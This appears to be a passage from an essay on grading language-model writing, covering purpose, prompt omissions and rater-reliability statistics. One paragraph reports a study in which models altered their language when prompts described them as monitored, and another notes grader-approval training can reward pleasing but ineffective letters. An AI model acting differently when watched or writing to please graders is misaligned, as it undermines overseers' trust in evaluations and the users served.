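4. So a model's text has no purpose, and primary-trait scoring has nothing to judge.

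The claim that models have no purposes is common in rhetoric and composition. Hinton quotes a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, as do Thieme and Amell, for the claim that text from a language model is "not grounded in communicative intent". Thieme and Amell accept this and write that readers who sense an intent have projected their own thoughts onto the machine. Hinton objects that Bender's group asserted its view of communication without arguing for it. If communication means an exchange between humans, then the definition itself excludes exchanges with machines, and we learn nothing about machines from that exclusion.

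One reason Bender and colleagues gave in 2021, that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, is also much weaker now that developers train models on conversations and on people's ratings of replies. Those ratings don't prove that a model has intentions, though. Whether a model has a purpose depends largely on what the word means. There is little reason to think a model wants the heating repaired, but it does have something like a purpose if the word means that a process adjusts a text to an end. If the user replaces "get him to commit to a repair" with "apologise for the late rent", the letter changes to suit the new instruction.

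The method doesn't need an answer, because the premise that a text gets its purpose only from its writer is false. A speechwriter may not care who wins the election, and a nine-year-old describing the boat may only want to finish before lunch. NAEP's scorers didn't know the writers' motives and didn't need to, since the guide described how well a text fit the purpose set by the task. If scoring required the writer to hold that purpose, they couldn't have scored the children's writing either.

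Bitzer's theory supports this reply, even though it is about orators. He held that the situation, not the speaker or the speaker's intent to persuade, is the ground of rhetorical activity and of its criticism. Hinton quotes Bitzer's sentence about discourse that changes reality through thought and action, and concludes that the speaker's thinking is central. But in that passage the audience's thought and action bring about the change. Bitzer did assume human speakers, and he describes them as perceiving the situation they answer, so it would be wrong to claim him as a theorist of machine writing. His theory still supports the reply because his standard of fit makes no use of the speaker's motives.

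The argument still partly holds when a text's success depends on who wrote it. A widow probably values a condolence letter partly because a friend took the time to write it. If she learns that a model wrote it, the same sentences may fail to comfort her. A guide that scored only the sentences would not account for this. The landlord, by contrast, has no reason to care who worded the request as long as the tenant agrees with what it says.

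Student writing often has a personal purpose of this kind too. Thieme and Amell remark that universities require it because students benefit from using writing to think in complex ways and to engage with other minds, not because the world needs more student papers. A model's essay can earn every mark on the rubric without anyone having learned anything, which is a serious objection to accepting it as coursework but has little bearing on whether it meets the criteria.

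### Agency and the automated reader

The argument can also be made in terms of agency, the capacity to act on others through speech, instead of purpose. Carolyn Miller's *What Can Automation Tell Us About Agency?* (2007) considers the machine as the reader rather than the writer. Miller informally asked teachers of writing and speaking about automated assessment. According to Reid's *Synthetic Speech and Negotiation* (2020), she imagined a program called AutoSpeech-Easy that graded student speeches on their words, body language and expressiveness. Teachers resisted the idea, and Miller attributed their resistance to the loss of the audience, which she said would leave the student "in a rhetorical desert".

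Miller concluded that agency belongs to the event rather than to the speaker or the audience. She described it as the energy of a performance, which arises when speaker and audience each attribute agency to the other. Because people are unwilling to attribute agency to grading software, she thought such software was rhetorically ineffective and morally problematic.

The landlord who receives the letter attributes agency to the tenant because she might complain to the council, and she attributes agency to him because he can send an engineer. This meets Miller's condition for a rhetorical event, even though a model chose the words. When a model writes the letter in a test and an LLM judge marks it, nobody attributes agency to anyone, so on Miller's account there is no rhetorical event. The mark may still be useful as a prediction of how the letter would do if somebody sent it, just as engineers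 learn about car safety from crashes with nobody in the car. The moral half of Miller's complaint concerns students who must perform for a reader that isn't there, so it doesn't apply to a test of a model.

Reid reports an objection from another rhetorician, Thomas Rickert, that Miller's account lets human attribution settle the question of agency in advance. *The Moral Act of Attributing Agency to Nonhumans* summarizes the disagreement by saying that agency emerges through attribution for Miller and is always already present for Rickert. Hinton points out that Miller wrote when few people had practice talking to machines, and that a modern audience may find it much easier to credit them with a presence. If so, machines have gained agency in Miller's sense partly because their users' habits changed. That makes attributed agency a doubtful test of whether a model can write to a purpose, though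 it may be a good guide to how readers will take the result.

### From one letter to what a model can do

So a grader can judge how well a model's letter fits its task without believing that the model wants anything. But the mark doesn't necessarily show how well the model writes letters. NAEP read pupils' papers as samples of a skill, and developers usually treat a model's responses the same way, but the inference from text to ability works differently for a model.

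A model samples each response from a probability distribution, so with the usual settings the same prompt can produce a different response each time. Suppose that 60 per cent of a model's letters for the landlord prompt score 4 and the other 40 per cent score 2. The mean score is 3.2, and the standard deviation is about 0.98. A tester who samples one letter sees a 4 or a 2 and cannot tell how common that score is. The standard error of the mean is about 0.2 with 25 letters and about 0.1 with 100.

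The distribution also shifts with the prompt. Asking for a "polite" letter instead of a "short" one might raise the share of letters with no date. To learn how well a model writes repair requests in general, the tester needs a range of prompts. If m prompts are a random sample of such requests and the tester draws n responses to each, then

(standard error)² = a²/m + b²/(m × n)

Here a is the standard deviation of the mean scores from prompt to prompt, and b is the standard deviation of the scores within one prompt. More draws from the same prompt shrink only the term with b in it, so a hundred responses to one prompt are good evidence about that prompt but rather poor evidence about the model. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.98, those hundred responses give a standard error of about 0.61, whereas a hundred responses spread evenly over twenty prompts give about 0.17.

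Some of the shifts come from parts of the prompt that have nothing to do with the task. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that models' language changed systematically with whether the prompt described them as monitored or isolated. The paper explains the pattern with Goffman's work on how people present themselves in front of observers and offstage, and finds "something functionally analogous" to sensitivity to an audience. The prompt's vocabulary probably had some effect too, because a prompt that described the isolated condition in different words produced language between that of the monitored and isolated conditions. If the models had responded only to whether anyone was watching, the two descriptions of isolation should have produced similar language. Whatever the cause, a prompt that reads like an exam may elicit different letters from those a tenant would get.

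Students' writing varies too, so one essay is weak evidence about a student. But a tester can't ask a student for a hundred letters, each written with no memory of the others, as they can with a model. The tester can also draw on common knowledge of how people's skills carry over to similar tasks. A student who writes to a landlord, names the fault and asks for a day presumably understands why the landlord needs both, and will manage a similar letter to a garage. With a model, it is safer to test the garage letter as well than to assume the skill carries over.

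A score may also partly reflect the ability of the person who wrote the prompt. *Rhetorical Information Theory* points out that forming a prompt is itself a kind of rhetorical invention. The fuller prompt included the fact that the landlord puts off repairs, so a person had already noticed the main obstacle. A high score on that prompt shows that the model can write for a situation someone else has analysed. The bare request for a letter about broken heating tests more, because the model has to produce something useful without that analysis.

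### Writing for the examiner

In school, a piece of writing often has a different audience from the stated one. James Britton and colleagues, in *The Development of Writing Abilities (11–18)* (1975), sorted about two thousand pieces of British school writing by function and audience. Roughly half addressed the teacher as examiner. Such writing shows the teacher what the pupil knows, which the teacher generally knows already.

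Writing for an examiner does respond to a real situation. Thieme and Amell point out that degrees, scholarships and students' futures depend partly on written assignments. A school letter to a landlord therefore belongs to two situations, an invented one with a landlord and a real one with an examiner. A sensible pupil writes for the examiner, who can give the good mark the pupil needs. This may be one reason the stated audience made so little difference in Woodworth and Keech's study.

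Models trained on graders' approval are in a similar position. A grader comparing two letters to a landlord doesn't need the boiler fixed. Compliments are pleasant to read, and a missing date does the grader no harm. If graders often choose letters like Response B, training will make such letters more common, and tenants will receive them without any landlord having judged them. A primary-trait guide is meant to correct for this by instructing graders to reward what would work on the landlord.

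Pupils who have learned to please examiners also write to friends and employers, and learn from the replies that other readers want other things. Pupils also have motives of their own, which may conflict with the assignment. A model that writes a letter asking a landlord to fix the heating ordinarily doesn't find out whether the landlord fixed it. Unless the developer collects such outcomes and trains on them, the grader's preferences are the main source of correction for the model's letters.

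### When the prompt leaves things out

People seldom describe their situation to a chatbot as fully as a test writer would. Anson and Cole (2026), in *Generative AI Does All the Work for the Writer*, asked ChatGPT to "Write a for-sale ad for my used ten-speed bike". The prompt specified no buyer, no place of publication and no facts about the bike beyond its gears. The ad had bracketed blanks for the brand, frame size, colour, price, location and contact details. It also stated, with no basis in the prompt, that the bike had a comfortable saddle, a water bottle holder, a kickstand and reflectors, and that the seller had serviced it regularly and was upgrading to a new model.

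The same output thus leaves a blank for one missing fact, the price, and makes up another, the kickstand. The blank can't mislead anyone, because the seller has to fill it in. The kickstand is worse, because a seller in a hurry may not notice it and a buyer may then expect one. A grading guide for the advertisement could sensibly accept marked gaps and make "states nothing about the bike that the seller did not supply" a minimum requirement.

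Missing purposes are harder to spot. Anson and Cole observe that a seller would stress reliability to a commuter, recreation to a weekend rider, and a bargain price if a quick sale mattered most. An eBay listing would be shorter than a newspaper advertisement with personal touches. They conclude that the software can't make these choices because it has no access to the seller's context or goals. Their example supports a narrower conclusion. A professional copywriter given the same sentence would also know nothing about the kickstand but, unlike ChatGPT, would probably call the seller before writing. Anson and Cole also do not report what ChatGPT produced when the prompt named the buyer and the purpose.

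The usual advice puts the work on the user. Writing Commons' *How to Use AI to Adopt an Appropriate Rhetorical Stance* tells people to settle the exigence, audience and constraints before they prompt. That is sound advice for a student, but many people turn to a chatbot because they find such analysis difficult. A more useful division depends on what is missing:

| Missing from the prompt | Who can supply it | What a good response might do |
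|---|---|---|
| Facts, such as the price or the day the heating failed | Only the user | Ask, or leave a marked gap |
| Audience | The user, though the request often implies it | Assume the obvious reader and mention the assumption |
| Purpose | The user, though the request often implies it | Follow the implied purpose, or ask if different purposes would need different texts |
| Conventions, such as length and greeting | The model | Choose something normal for that kind of text |

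In the landlord request, the missing purpose is easy to infer. The tenant wants the repair done this week, so a leisurely letter is an avoidable mistake. The purpose is harder to infer from "Write to my landlord about the heating", because the tenant may want a repair, a rent reduction or a written record for a dispute, and each needs a different letter.

The model may also have information that the grader lacks. Hinton expected future systems to draw on earlier conversations to personalise their replies, and some chat services now do this. If the tenant mentioned last week that her landlord is called Mr Hale, a letter addressed to Mr Hale is correct, but a grader who sees only today's prompt may mark the name as invented. Graders therefore need to see all the information the model had.

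A test writer who leaves information out of a prompt has to decide what purpose the omission serves. If the guide rewards advertisements that appeal to commuters but the prompt never mentions commuters, a model loses marks for failing to guess. The fair choices are to mention commuters in the prompt, accept advertisements aimed at any reasonable buyer, or make the model's handling of the omission the trait being graded. In the last case, a clarifying question may deserve the top mark. It would score 1 under the landlord guide because a question to the tenant doesn't request a repair, so the test would need either a different guide or someone to answer the question and let the model continue.

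If the test writer doesn't specify the rhetorical situation, the graders will each imagine one, often without noticing. One grader of a bike advertisement pictures a student who must sell by Friday and rewards a low price at the top. Another pictures a cycling enthusiast and marks the same advertisement down for saying little about the frame. Each grader may be consistent across advertisements, but their scores will still disagree.

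## When one criterion produces more agreement than an overall grade

A single stated criterion should bring graders' scores closer together when they picture different readers for the same text, because it gives them all the same thing to look for. It often does, but an overall grade is more reliable for some tasks and some graders. The most common way of reporting agreement can also make a criterion look much more reliable than it is.

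### Four measures of agreement

*Percent agreement* is the share of responses to which two graders give the same score. It does not correct for agreement by chance. Two graders who mark nearly every response as "met" will have high percent agreement even if neither has read the responses.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for luck. If p is the observed proportion of agreements and c is the proportion expected by chance, then

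kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

We calculate c, the rate of agreement expected by chance, by supposing that each grader gives the same number of each verdict as they actually did, but at random. Kappa is 1 if the graders always agree, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often.

Take a made-up case in which two graders check 100 responses against one criterion. Each marks it as met 95 times, and they agree on 92 responses. Only one table fits those totals:

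| | Second grader: met | Second grader: not met |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: met | 91 | 4 |
| First grader: not met | 4 | 1 |

By chance, both graders would mark 90.25% of the responses as "met" (0.95 × 0.95) and 0.25% as "not met" (0.05 × 0.05). Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. If each grader had marked half of the responses as "met", the same 92 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.84.

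The figure is low because each grader marked five responses as failing, but they had only one of these in common. A developer who wants to use the criterion to catch bad responses would learn from the figure that the graders don't agree on which ones are bad.

With so few failures, however, kappa is also unstable. If the graders had found two failures in common, they would have agreed on 94 responses and kappa would have been 0.37. With none in common, they would have agreed on 90 and kappa would have been −0.05. The kappa of 0.16 is therefore weak evidence that the graders are bad at the task. The developer could add responses that are likely to fail, but the new kappa would then describe the enriched set rather than the model's ordinary output.

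Plain kappa suits yes-or-no criteria. On a scale with ordered levels it has a drawback, because it treats a 3 against a 4 as seriously as a 1 against a 4. *Quadratic-weighted kappa* counts each disagreement by the square of its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose two graders use the four-level landlord guide on 100 letters. Each gives every score 25 times, and they agree on 60 letters. The mean squared difference expected by chance is 2.5. If they are one level apart on the other 40 letters, the observed difference is 0.4 and weighted kappa is 0.84. If they are two levels apart on those 40, the observed difference is 1.6 and weighted kappa is 0.36. Plain kappa is 0.47 in both cases.

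The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the proportion of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the texts:

ICC = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance due to graders and error)

Some versions count a constant difference in harshness as error, and others ignore it. If one grader always gives each letter exactly one point less than the other does, a version that ignores this difference equals 1, although the two graders never give the same mark.

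Percent agreement is a poor basis for comparing a yes-or-no criterion with a longer scale. NCES, the American statistics agency that reports NAEP's results, published agreement figures for essays that twelfth-graders wrote in 2002 and raters scored from 1 to 6 (*Range of response codes, percentage exact agreement, and intraclass correlation*). On one topic, two raters gave the same score to 51% of the essays, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.61. On another, they matched on 70%, and the ICC was 0.86. Both topics had much lower raw agreement than the made-up criterion's 92%, but much higher reliability.

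### Safety judges that pass nearly everything

High raw agreement with little reliability also occurs in real evaluations. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini respond to two groups of requests. One group of 300 asked for advice in regulated fields or for decisions about people, such as whether to hire someone. The other group of 56 concerned violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. Six LLM judges then answered six yes-or-no questions about each response in a single prompt: whether it refused, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, gave warnings, and took account of the cultural details in the request.

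The researchers also translated every request and response into five other languages and checked whether each judge gave the same verdicts in all six. They measured consistency with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement. It reads much like kappa but works for any number of graders. For the question of whether a response to the first group of requests was safe, they obtained these figures:

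| Judge | Matching verdicts across languages | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | undefined |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.75% | 0.29 |
| Command-A | 98.67% | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.07% | 0.51 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 87.25% | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.04% | 0.58 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest raw agreement and the highest alpha. Command-A's two figures imply that its rarer verdict made up less than 1% of its verdicts and seldom went to the same response in different languages. GPT-4o-mini, which was grading its own responses, gave the same verdict every time. Its alpha is undefined because chance agreement is also 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero. Its perfect consistency is not evidence that it can tell a safe response from an unsafe one.

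Agreement between the judges showed the same pattern. They agreed on whether an English response was a refusal 99.77% of the time for the first group of requests, with an alpha of 0.40, and 95.47% of the time for the second, with an alpha of 0.90. Refusals were very rare in the first group and common in the second, so the judges had many more chances to show that they could recognise one in the second group.

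Judging a single property doesn't guarantee agreement. For English responses in the second group, alpha was 0.90 for refusal but only 0.03 for cultural sensitivity. A refusal is usually plain from the wording, whereas "cultural sensitivity" can mean several things. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read Gemini's explanations in English and Hindi and found that it sometimes took the term to mean the presence of cultural details and sometimes the absence of stereotypes. Judges also differed over what counts as "safe". Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the first group's responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, and the six judges' alpha for safety in English was −0.04. A narrower criterion, such as "tells the user to consult a licensed adviser", would probably have produced more agreement.

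The study has no human verdicts, so it can't show which judge was right. The researchers used Google Translate, and a translation that dropped a hedge or a warning could have justified a different verdict. The judges were models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be more consistent. No judge gave an overall grade, so comparing one criterion with an overall grade requires other evidence.

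### Graders who value different things

A simple model shows how one criterion can increase agreement. Suppose that a grader notices several traits in a response, gives each some weight and adds them up. With two traits,

overall score = w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + error

For the landlord letters, T₁ might be how firmly the letter asks for a repair date and T₂ how courteous it is. All the figures in this model are illustrations. Let both traits have a variance of 1, let them be uncorrelated, and suppose for now that the graders make no errors. One grader uses weights of 0.8 for firmness and 0.2 for courtesy, and the other uses 0.2 and 0.8. Then

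- covariance of their scores = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32
- variance of each grader's scores = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68
- correlation = 0.32 / 0.68 = 0.47

The two graders see the same things in every letter, yet their overall scores correlate at only 0.47 because they want different things from a letter. If both score firmness alone, the correlation rises to 1. Real graders make errors, and if those errors have variance e, the correlation on one trait is 1 / (1 + e). Scoring firmness alone would produce less agreement than the error-free overall scores only if e exceeded 1.125, which is more than the variance of firmness itself.

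Graders without instructions seem to differ in this way. *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?* (Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh, 2023) describes a 1961 study in which Paul Diederich and colleagues had 53 readers from different professions grade 300 texts without criteria. The average correlation between readers ranged from 0.22 among business executives to 0.41 among English teachers, and every text received at least five different grades. The readers fell into five types, depending on whether they cared most about ideas, form, style, mechanics or wording.

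A rubric with several criteria and fixed weights stops graders from choosing their own weights, just as a single criterion does. Training can do the same if it works. Once graders share the same weights, a single criterion may no longer produce more agreement unless it has some other advantage.

### When the overall score is more reliable

Now suppose both graders weight the two traits equally, the traits correlate at 0.6, and each grader judges each trait with an independent error whose variance is 0.5. When a grader adds the traits, the real differences between letters have a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2, and the errors have a variance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Reliability is therefore 3.2 / 4.2, or 0.76, compared with 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, for one trait alone.

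The overall score is more reliable because the grader's errors partly cancel out, while a letter that is good on one trait is usually good on the other as well. If the traits are uncorrelated, the overall score is only as reliable as one trait. If they correlate at −0.3, so that firm letters tend to be rude, its reliability falls to 0.58. The gain also depends on the errors being independent, and the halo effect can make them correlate. If each grader's errors on the two traits correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the overall score drops back to 0.67.

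| Graders' weights | Correlation between traits | Error variance per trait | Overall score | One trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Equal for both | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Equal for both | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Equal for both | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

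The last two columns give the expected correlation between the two graders. Graders can weight the traits somewhat differently and still agree more on the overall score than on a single criterion. With traits that correlate at 0.6 and an error variance of 0.5, the two methods produce equal agreement when one grader weights the traits at about 0.72 and 0.28 and the other reverses those weights.

The table applies when both traits are equally hard to judge, but often one is easier. It is easier to judge whether a letter names a day this week than whether its tone is right. If the error variance for firmness is only 0.1, scoring firmness alone has a reliability of 0.91. With equal weights and correlated traits, the overall score has a reliability of only 0.84, because it still includes the harder judgement about courtesy.

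A single criterion tends to produce more agreement than an overall score when graders would weight traits very differently, when the traits don't correlate across responses, or when the criterion is easier to judge than the other traits. An overall score tends to produce more agreement when graders weight traits similarly and are judging several related traits that are hard to judge separately.

Whichever method the graders use, high reliability also requires responses that differ on what is being scored. Suppose a developer tests a strong model and nearly every letter asks for a day, so the variance of firmness falls from 1 to 0.25. If the error variance stays at 0.5, the criterion's reliability falls from 0.67 to 0.33. The graders are as accurate as before, but the responses differ less, as with the criterion that 95 of 100 responses met.

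### What essay marking found

The model predicts that training affects agreement, and the history of essay marking fits this. Huot recounts in *Writing Assessment as a Field of Study* that researchers had declared essay tests unreliable by 1912 and that the College Board, an American testing body, dropped them in 1941. Measurement specialists later developed holistic scoring to make independent readers agree, so trained holistic raters should be closer to the shared-weights case than Diederich's readers were.

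The German study by Schipolowski and Böhme tested raters who each had about 80 hours of training. They scored texts that 1,365 students in their eighth year of school wrote for seven informative and persuasive tasks. One group of seven raters answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each text, on points such as grammar, paragraphing and whether the main arguments were there. A second group of seven gave each text a global impression score on a five-level scale. In separate rounds, with the texts in a new order each time, the second group also scored content, style and correctness on four levels each. Two raters scored between 180 and 210 texts for each task.

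The median kappa for a single yes-or-no criterion was 0.46, at the low end of what the researchers considered usable, while the median ICC for the global impression was 0.69. Percent agreement was higher for the yes-or-no criteria, with a median of 83% compared with 57% for the global impression. Kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.15 for one content criterion to 0.80 for one structure criterion on one task. The vocabulary criterion was so unreliable on every task that the researchers dropped it.

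The yes-or-no format probably accounts for part of the gap, so the gap doesn't show that judging one property is less reliable than judging the whole. Vocabulary ranges from poor to rich, and a rater who has to call it adequate or inadequate must draw a line somewhere in between. Two raters with nearly the same opinion of a middling text can therefore give opposite answers, whereas on a five-level scale they might be one level apart.

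The single-dimension scales are a fairer comparison because the same raters used them on the same texts. Their median ICCs were 0.71 for content, 0.66 for correctness and 0.62 for style, against 0.69 for the global impression. Narrowing the question made little difference to these raters' agreement, presumably because their training had already taught them to weight the traits similarly. The sum of all 14 yes-or-no criteria had a reliability of 0.73, much higher than that of a typical single criterion, as the model predicts when errors partly cancel.

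At the end, the raters rescored 30 texts per task. Their median agreement with their own earlier scores was 0.84 on the scales and 0.71 on the yes-or-no criteria. This counts against Brown's claim that graders can't reliably repeat their holistic scores, at least when they have extensive training and sample texts for each level.

Bouwer and colleagues asked 36 untrained Dutch undergraduates to grade children's letters to a company about a promotion that had gone wrong. In one task, the 34 letters were about points from candy bars, and in the other, 34 letters were about toy Smurfs. One group of undergraduates gave a general impression from 1 to 10 with five considerations in mind, and another worked through a checklist of 15 features. A third group used a *benchmark* scale, placing each letter by comparing it with five sample letters of increasing quality.

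| Method | Reliability of one grader, candy task | Reliability of one grader, Smurf task |
|---|---|---|
| General impression | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Checklist | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Benchmark | 0.64 | 0.48 |

None of the differences between methods was statistically significant, and the general impression was the least reliable method on one task and the most reliable on the other. With only 34 letters per task, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

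The difference was clearer when the researchers split the variance of the scores by source. Differences between graders accounted for 35% of the variance in general-impression scores but only 8% with the checklist or the benchmarks. Much of this came from harshness, with some graders giving lower marks to everything. The reliability figures in the table exclude harshness because it doesn't change how a grader ranks the letters, but it can decide whether a letter passes if the pass mark is 6. The checklist may have helped graders agree on how high the marks should be without making them agree more on the ranking.

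However, about 27% of the variance in checklist scores came from pupils doing better on one task than on the other, compared with 10% for the general impression. A checklist score on the candy letter therefore predicted less well than a general impression score how the same child would do on the Smurf letter. A single criterion written for one task could make this problem worse, which is another reason to test a model on both the letter to the landlord and the letter to the garage.

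Chamberlain, Francis and Herrick (2026), in *Assessor experience, not rubric type, determines grading reliability in biosciences coursework*, studied four years of undergraduate essay marking at a university. Two independent assessors marked each essay, using a holistic description of the standards for 212 and an analytic one for 62. They gave every essay both a holistic and an analytic score, and the two kinds of score didn't differ significantly, whichever description they used. Experienced assessors agreed more closely with the final awarded grade than less experienced ones did, and the researchers concluded that experience determines reliability more than the type of rubric does.

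Their evidence for the role of experience is suggestive, but if experienced assessors have more influence over the final grade, that influence partly explains why they agree with it more closely. The similarity of the two scores is also less informative than it looks, because the same person gave both to the same essay, and someone who has just awarded a 65 overall is unlikely to award parts that add up to 50. A stronger test would assign the two methods to different assessors, or to the same ones weeks apart.

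Other comparisons haven't consistently favored either method. In *A Study on Rater Reliability Under Holistic and Analytic Scoring*, Lin and Xiao had 15 raters score 300 samples from a college English placement test both ways. One rater was enough for a reliability coefficient of at least 0.8 with either method. That is far above the figures for the Dutch undergraduates, so who the raters are and how much the texts vary may matter more than the method. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019) calls the evidence on the two methods "mixed and inconclusive".

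### The little evidence on primary-trait scoring

Most of these studies compare an overall score with scores on several criteria, not with a score on the one trait that decides whether a text succeeds. Few studies directly measure the reliability of primary-trait scoring. Hudson and Veal (1981), in *An Empirical Investigation of Direct and Indirect Measures of Writing*, included primary-trait scoring in a trial at 24 high schools in Georgia, but they based their recommendations largely on cost. They favoured holistic scoring for testing minimum competence, with analytic scoring or an objective test as a check on some of the papers.

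The most direct comparison is Bauer's 1982 doctoral dissertation, *The Reliabilities and The Cost-Efficiencies of Three Methods of Assessment for Writing*. Bauer noted that nobody had compared the reliability of primary-trait scoring with that of the other two methods. She trained three groups of three teaching assistants, each group in a different method, and had every group grade the same 118 descriptive essays.

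| Method | Agreement between graders | Agreement of graders with themselves | Minutes per essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic | 0.874 | 0.890 | 4.14 |
| Holistic | 0.811 | 0.733 | 0.96 |
| Primary trait | 0.633 | 0.820 | 1.08 |

Primary-trait graders agreed with each other the least, contrary to what one would expect if a single criterion always helped. Yet each grader was fairly self-consistent. Each may have settled on a stable but different reading of the guide, much as the LLM judges seem to have done with "safe". If so, clearer levels or more sample papers might have improved agreement. The descriptive task may also have suited the method badly, since a description doesn't ask a reader, such as a landlord, to take an action that would define success.

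The study is too small to settle the matter. With three graders per method and one set of essays, one unusual grader could have produced much of the gap, and the study can't separate differences between the groups of graders from differences between the methods. The holistic figures are also odd, because graders normally agree with themselves at least as well as they agree with each other.

Bauer's timings allow a further comparison. One analytic grade took about as long as four primary-trait or four holistic grades. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of k grades from the reliability r of one:

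reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Four primary-trait grades by different people would have a reliability of about 0.87, almost the same as one analytic grade, and four holistic grades would reach about 0.94. Holistic scoring was therefore the most reliable of the three methods per minute of grading in her study, though she didn't count the time needed to write each guide.

The results from Bauer's teaching assistants and the German raters don't show which method will work better for a model's letters. A developer can test this by having two people score the same letters for the decisive criterion and for overall quality, in separate rounds with the letters reordered each time. The criterion should have several levels, as in the landlord guide, so that its format doesn't put it at a disadvantage. The set should also include plenty of letters that fail.

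If the test uses only 100 letters, a gap between reliabilities of 0.76 and 0.67 could easily be chance. The standard error of a correlation r from n letters is roughly (1 − r²) / √n, which for 100 letters is about 0.04 at 0.76 and about 0.06 at 0.67. With 400 letters, both standard errors halve, and the same gap would be fairly convincing.

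## Whether a score on one criterion measures that criterion

Testing 400 letters can show that two graders agree on a criterion score, but not that the score reflects the criterion. Suppose both graders like courteous letters and so score them a little generously on the deadline. Their deadline scores will then match partly because both graders responded to the courtesy. A developer who chose a model by those scores could end up with letters that are more polite but no more likely to include a repair date.

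### Real and illusory halo

The psychologist Edward Thorndike found this error in the ratings that American officers gave to other soldiers. *Procedures in employment psychology* gives the correlations between one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets' intelligence and his ratings of their leadership (0.58), physique (0.51) and character (0.64). For three other raters, Thorndike (1920) reported that physique correlated on average 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. He thought the correlations "too high and too even". A man's build is a poor guide to his intelligence, and real relations between such different qualities should vary more than these did. Thorndike attributed the correlations to "a halo belonging to the individual as a whole" that had spread over the separate ratings.

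Some of the correlation between two criteria may be real, however. A model that asks clearly for a repair date may also be good at thanking the landlord, because both depend on skill at writing letters. Eckes and Jin (2022) distinguish this "true" halo from "illusory" halo, which comes from the rater's distortions. The correlation in a set of scores normally includes both. Below, "halo" alone means illusory halo.

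When graders share a halo, they agree more. Let firmness about the date (F) and courtesy (C) be uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and let each score pick up a share k of the other quality:

score for firmness = F + kC + error

score for courtesy = C + kF + error

With independent errors of variance 0.5, the results are:

| Share k | Correlation between two graders' firmness scores | Correlation of a firmness score with actual firmness | Correlation between one grader's two scores |
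|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

As k rises, reliability improves and validity falls, but only if courtesy shifts the graders' scores in the same direction. If it makes one grader generous and the other suspicious, they will agree less, and the developer will at least see that something is wrong.

### One rater for four traits, or four raters

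A high correlation between scores on two criteria is weak evidence of a halo effect, since the qualities may really go together. A better test compares raters who score several criteria with raters who each score only one. Both groups score the same texts, so any extra correlation in the first group comes from scoring the criteria together.

In *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (2012), Lai, Wolfe and Vickers ran this test on 2,000 expository essays by seventh-grade pupils. Four groups of 40 raters each scored one trait from 0 to 3: development of ideas, organisation, voice (the writer's expressive manner) or conventions (spelling, grammar and the like). A fifth group scored all four traits, and a sixth gave holistic scores. Two raters from each group read every essay, and the researchers added their scores together.

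| Pair of traits | Correlation, one trait per rater | Correlation, four traits per rater |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organisation | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Development and voice | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Organisation and voice | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Development and conventions | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Organisation and conventions | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Voice and conventions | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Every correlation was 0.12 to 0.17 higher when one rater scored all four traits. These differences probably understate the halo. Random error pulls correlations down, and the four-trait raters made more of it: two of them correlated at only 0.39 to 0.49 on a given trait, compared with 0.47 to 0.55 for the single-trait raters. The usual correction is

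corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

For development and organisation, the correction raises the single-trait correlation from 0.56 to 0.84 and the four-trait correlation from 0.73 to about 1.17, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. The formula assumes that errors on the two traits are independent, and here they evidently weren't. A rater who was too generous about an essay's ideas tended to be too generous about its organisation.

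Even so, most of the correlation remained when no rater scored more than one trait. Lai and colleagues examined the remaining correlation with *factor analysis*, which looks for a small number of underlying quantities that could produce the observed correlations. Using only the holistic and single-trait scores, they could distinguish at best two factors, conventions and everything else, and these correlated at 0.85. They estimated the correlation between organisation and voice at 0.99, so the raters who scored voice had in effect produced a second set of organisation scores. *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores* (2015), the journal version of the study, reaches the same conclusion about two factors.

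Another of their models gave each trait its own factor and added a general factor for each method of scoring. The general factor for the four-trait raters had four to six times the variance of any trait factor. The general factor for the single-trait raters had about twice the variance of a trait factor, and the two general factors correlated at 0.91. Lai and colleagues found it odd that the single-trait raters had a general factor, because these raters had no other scores to be influenced by. One possible explanation is that pupils who organise well may also develop their ideas well. Another is that every rater may form an overall impression of an essay, whatever trait they have to score. The correlations alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because a halo that all raters share has the same statistical effect as a real general ability.

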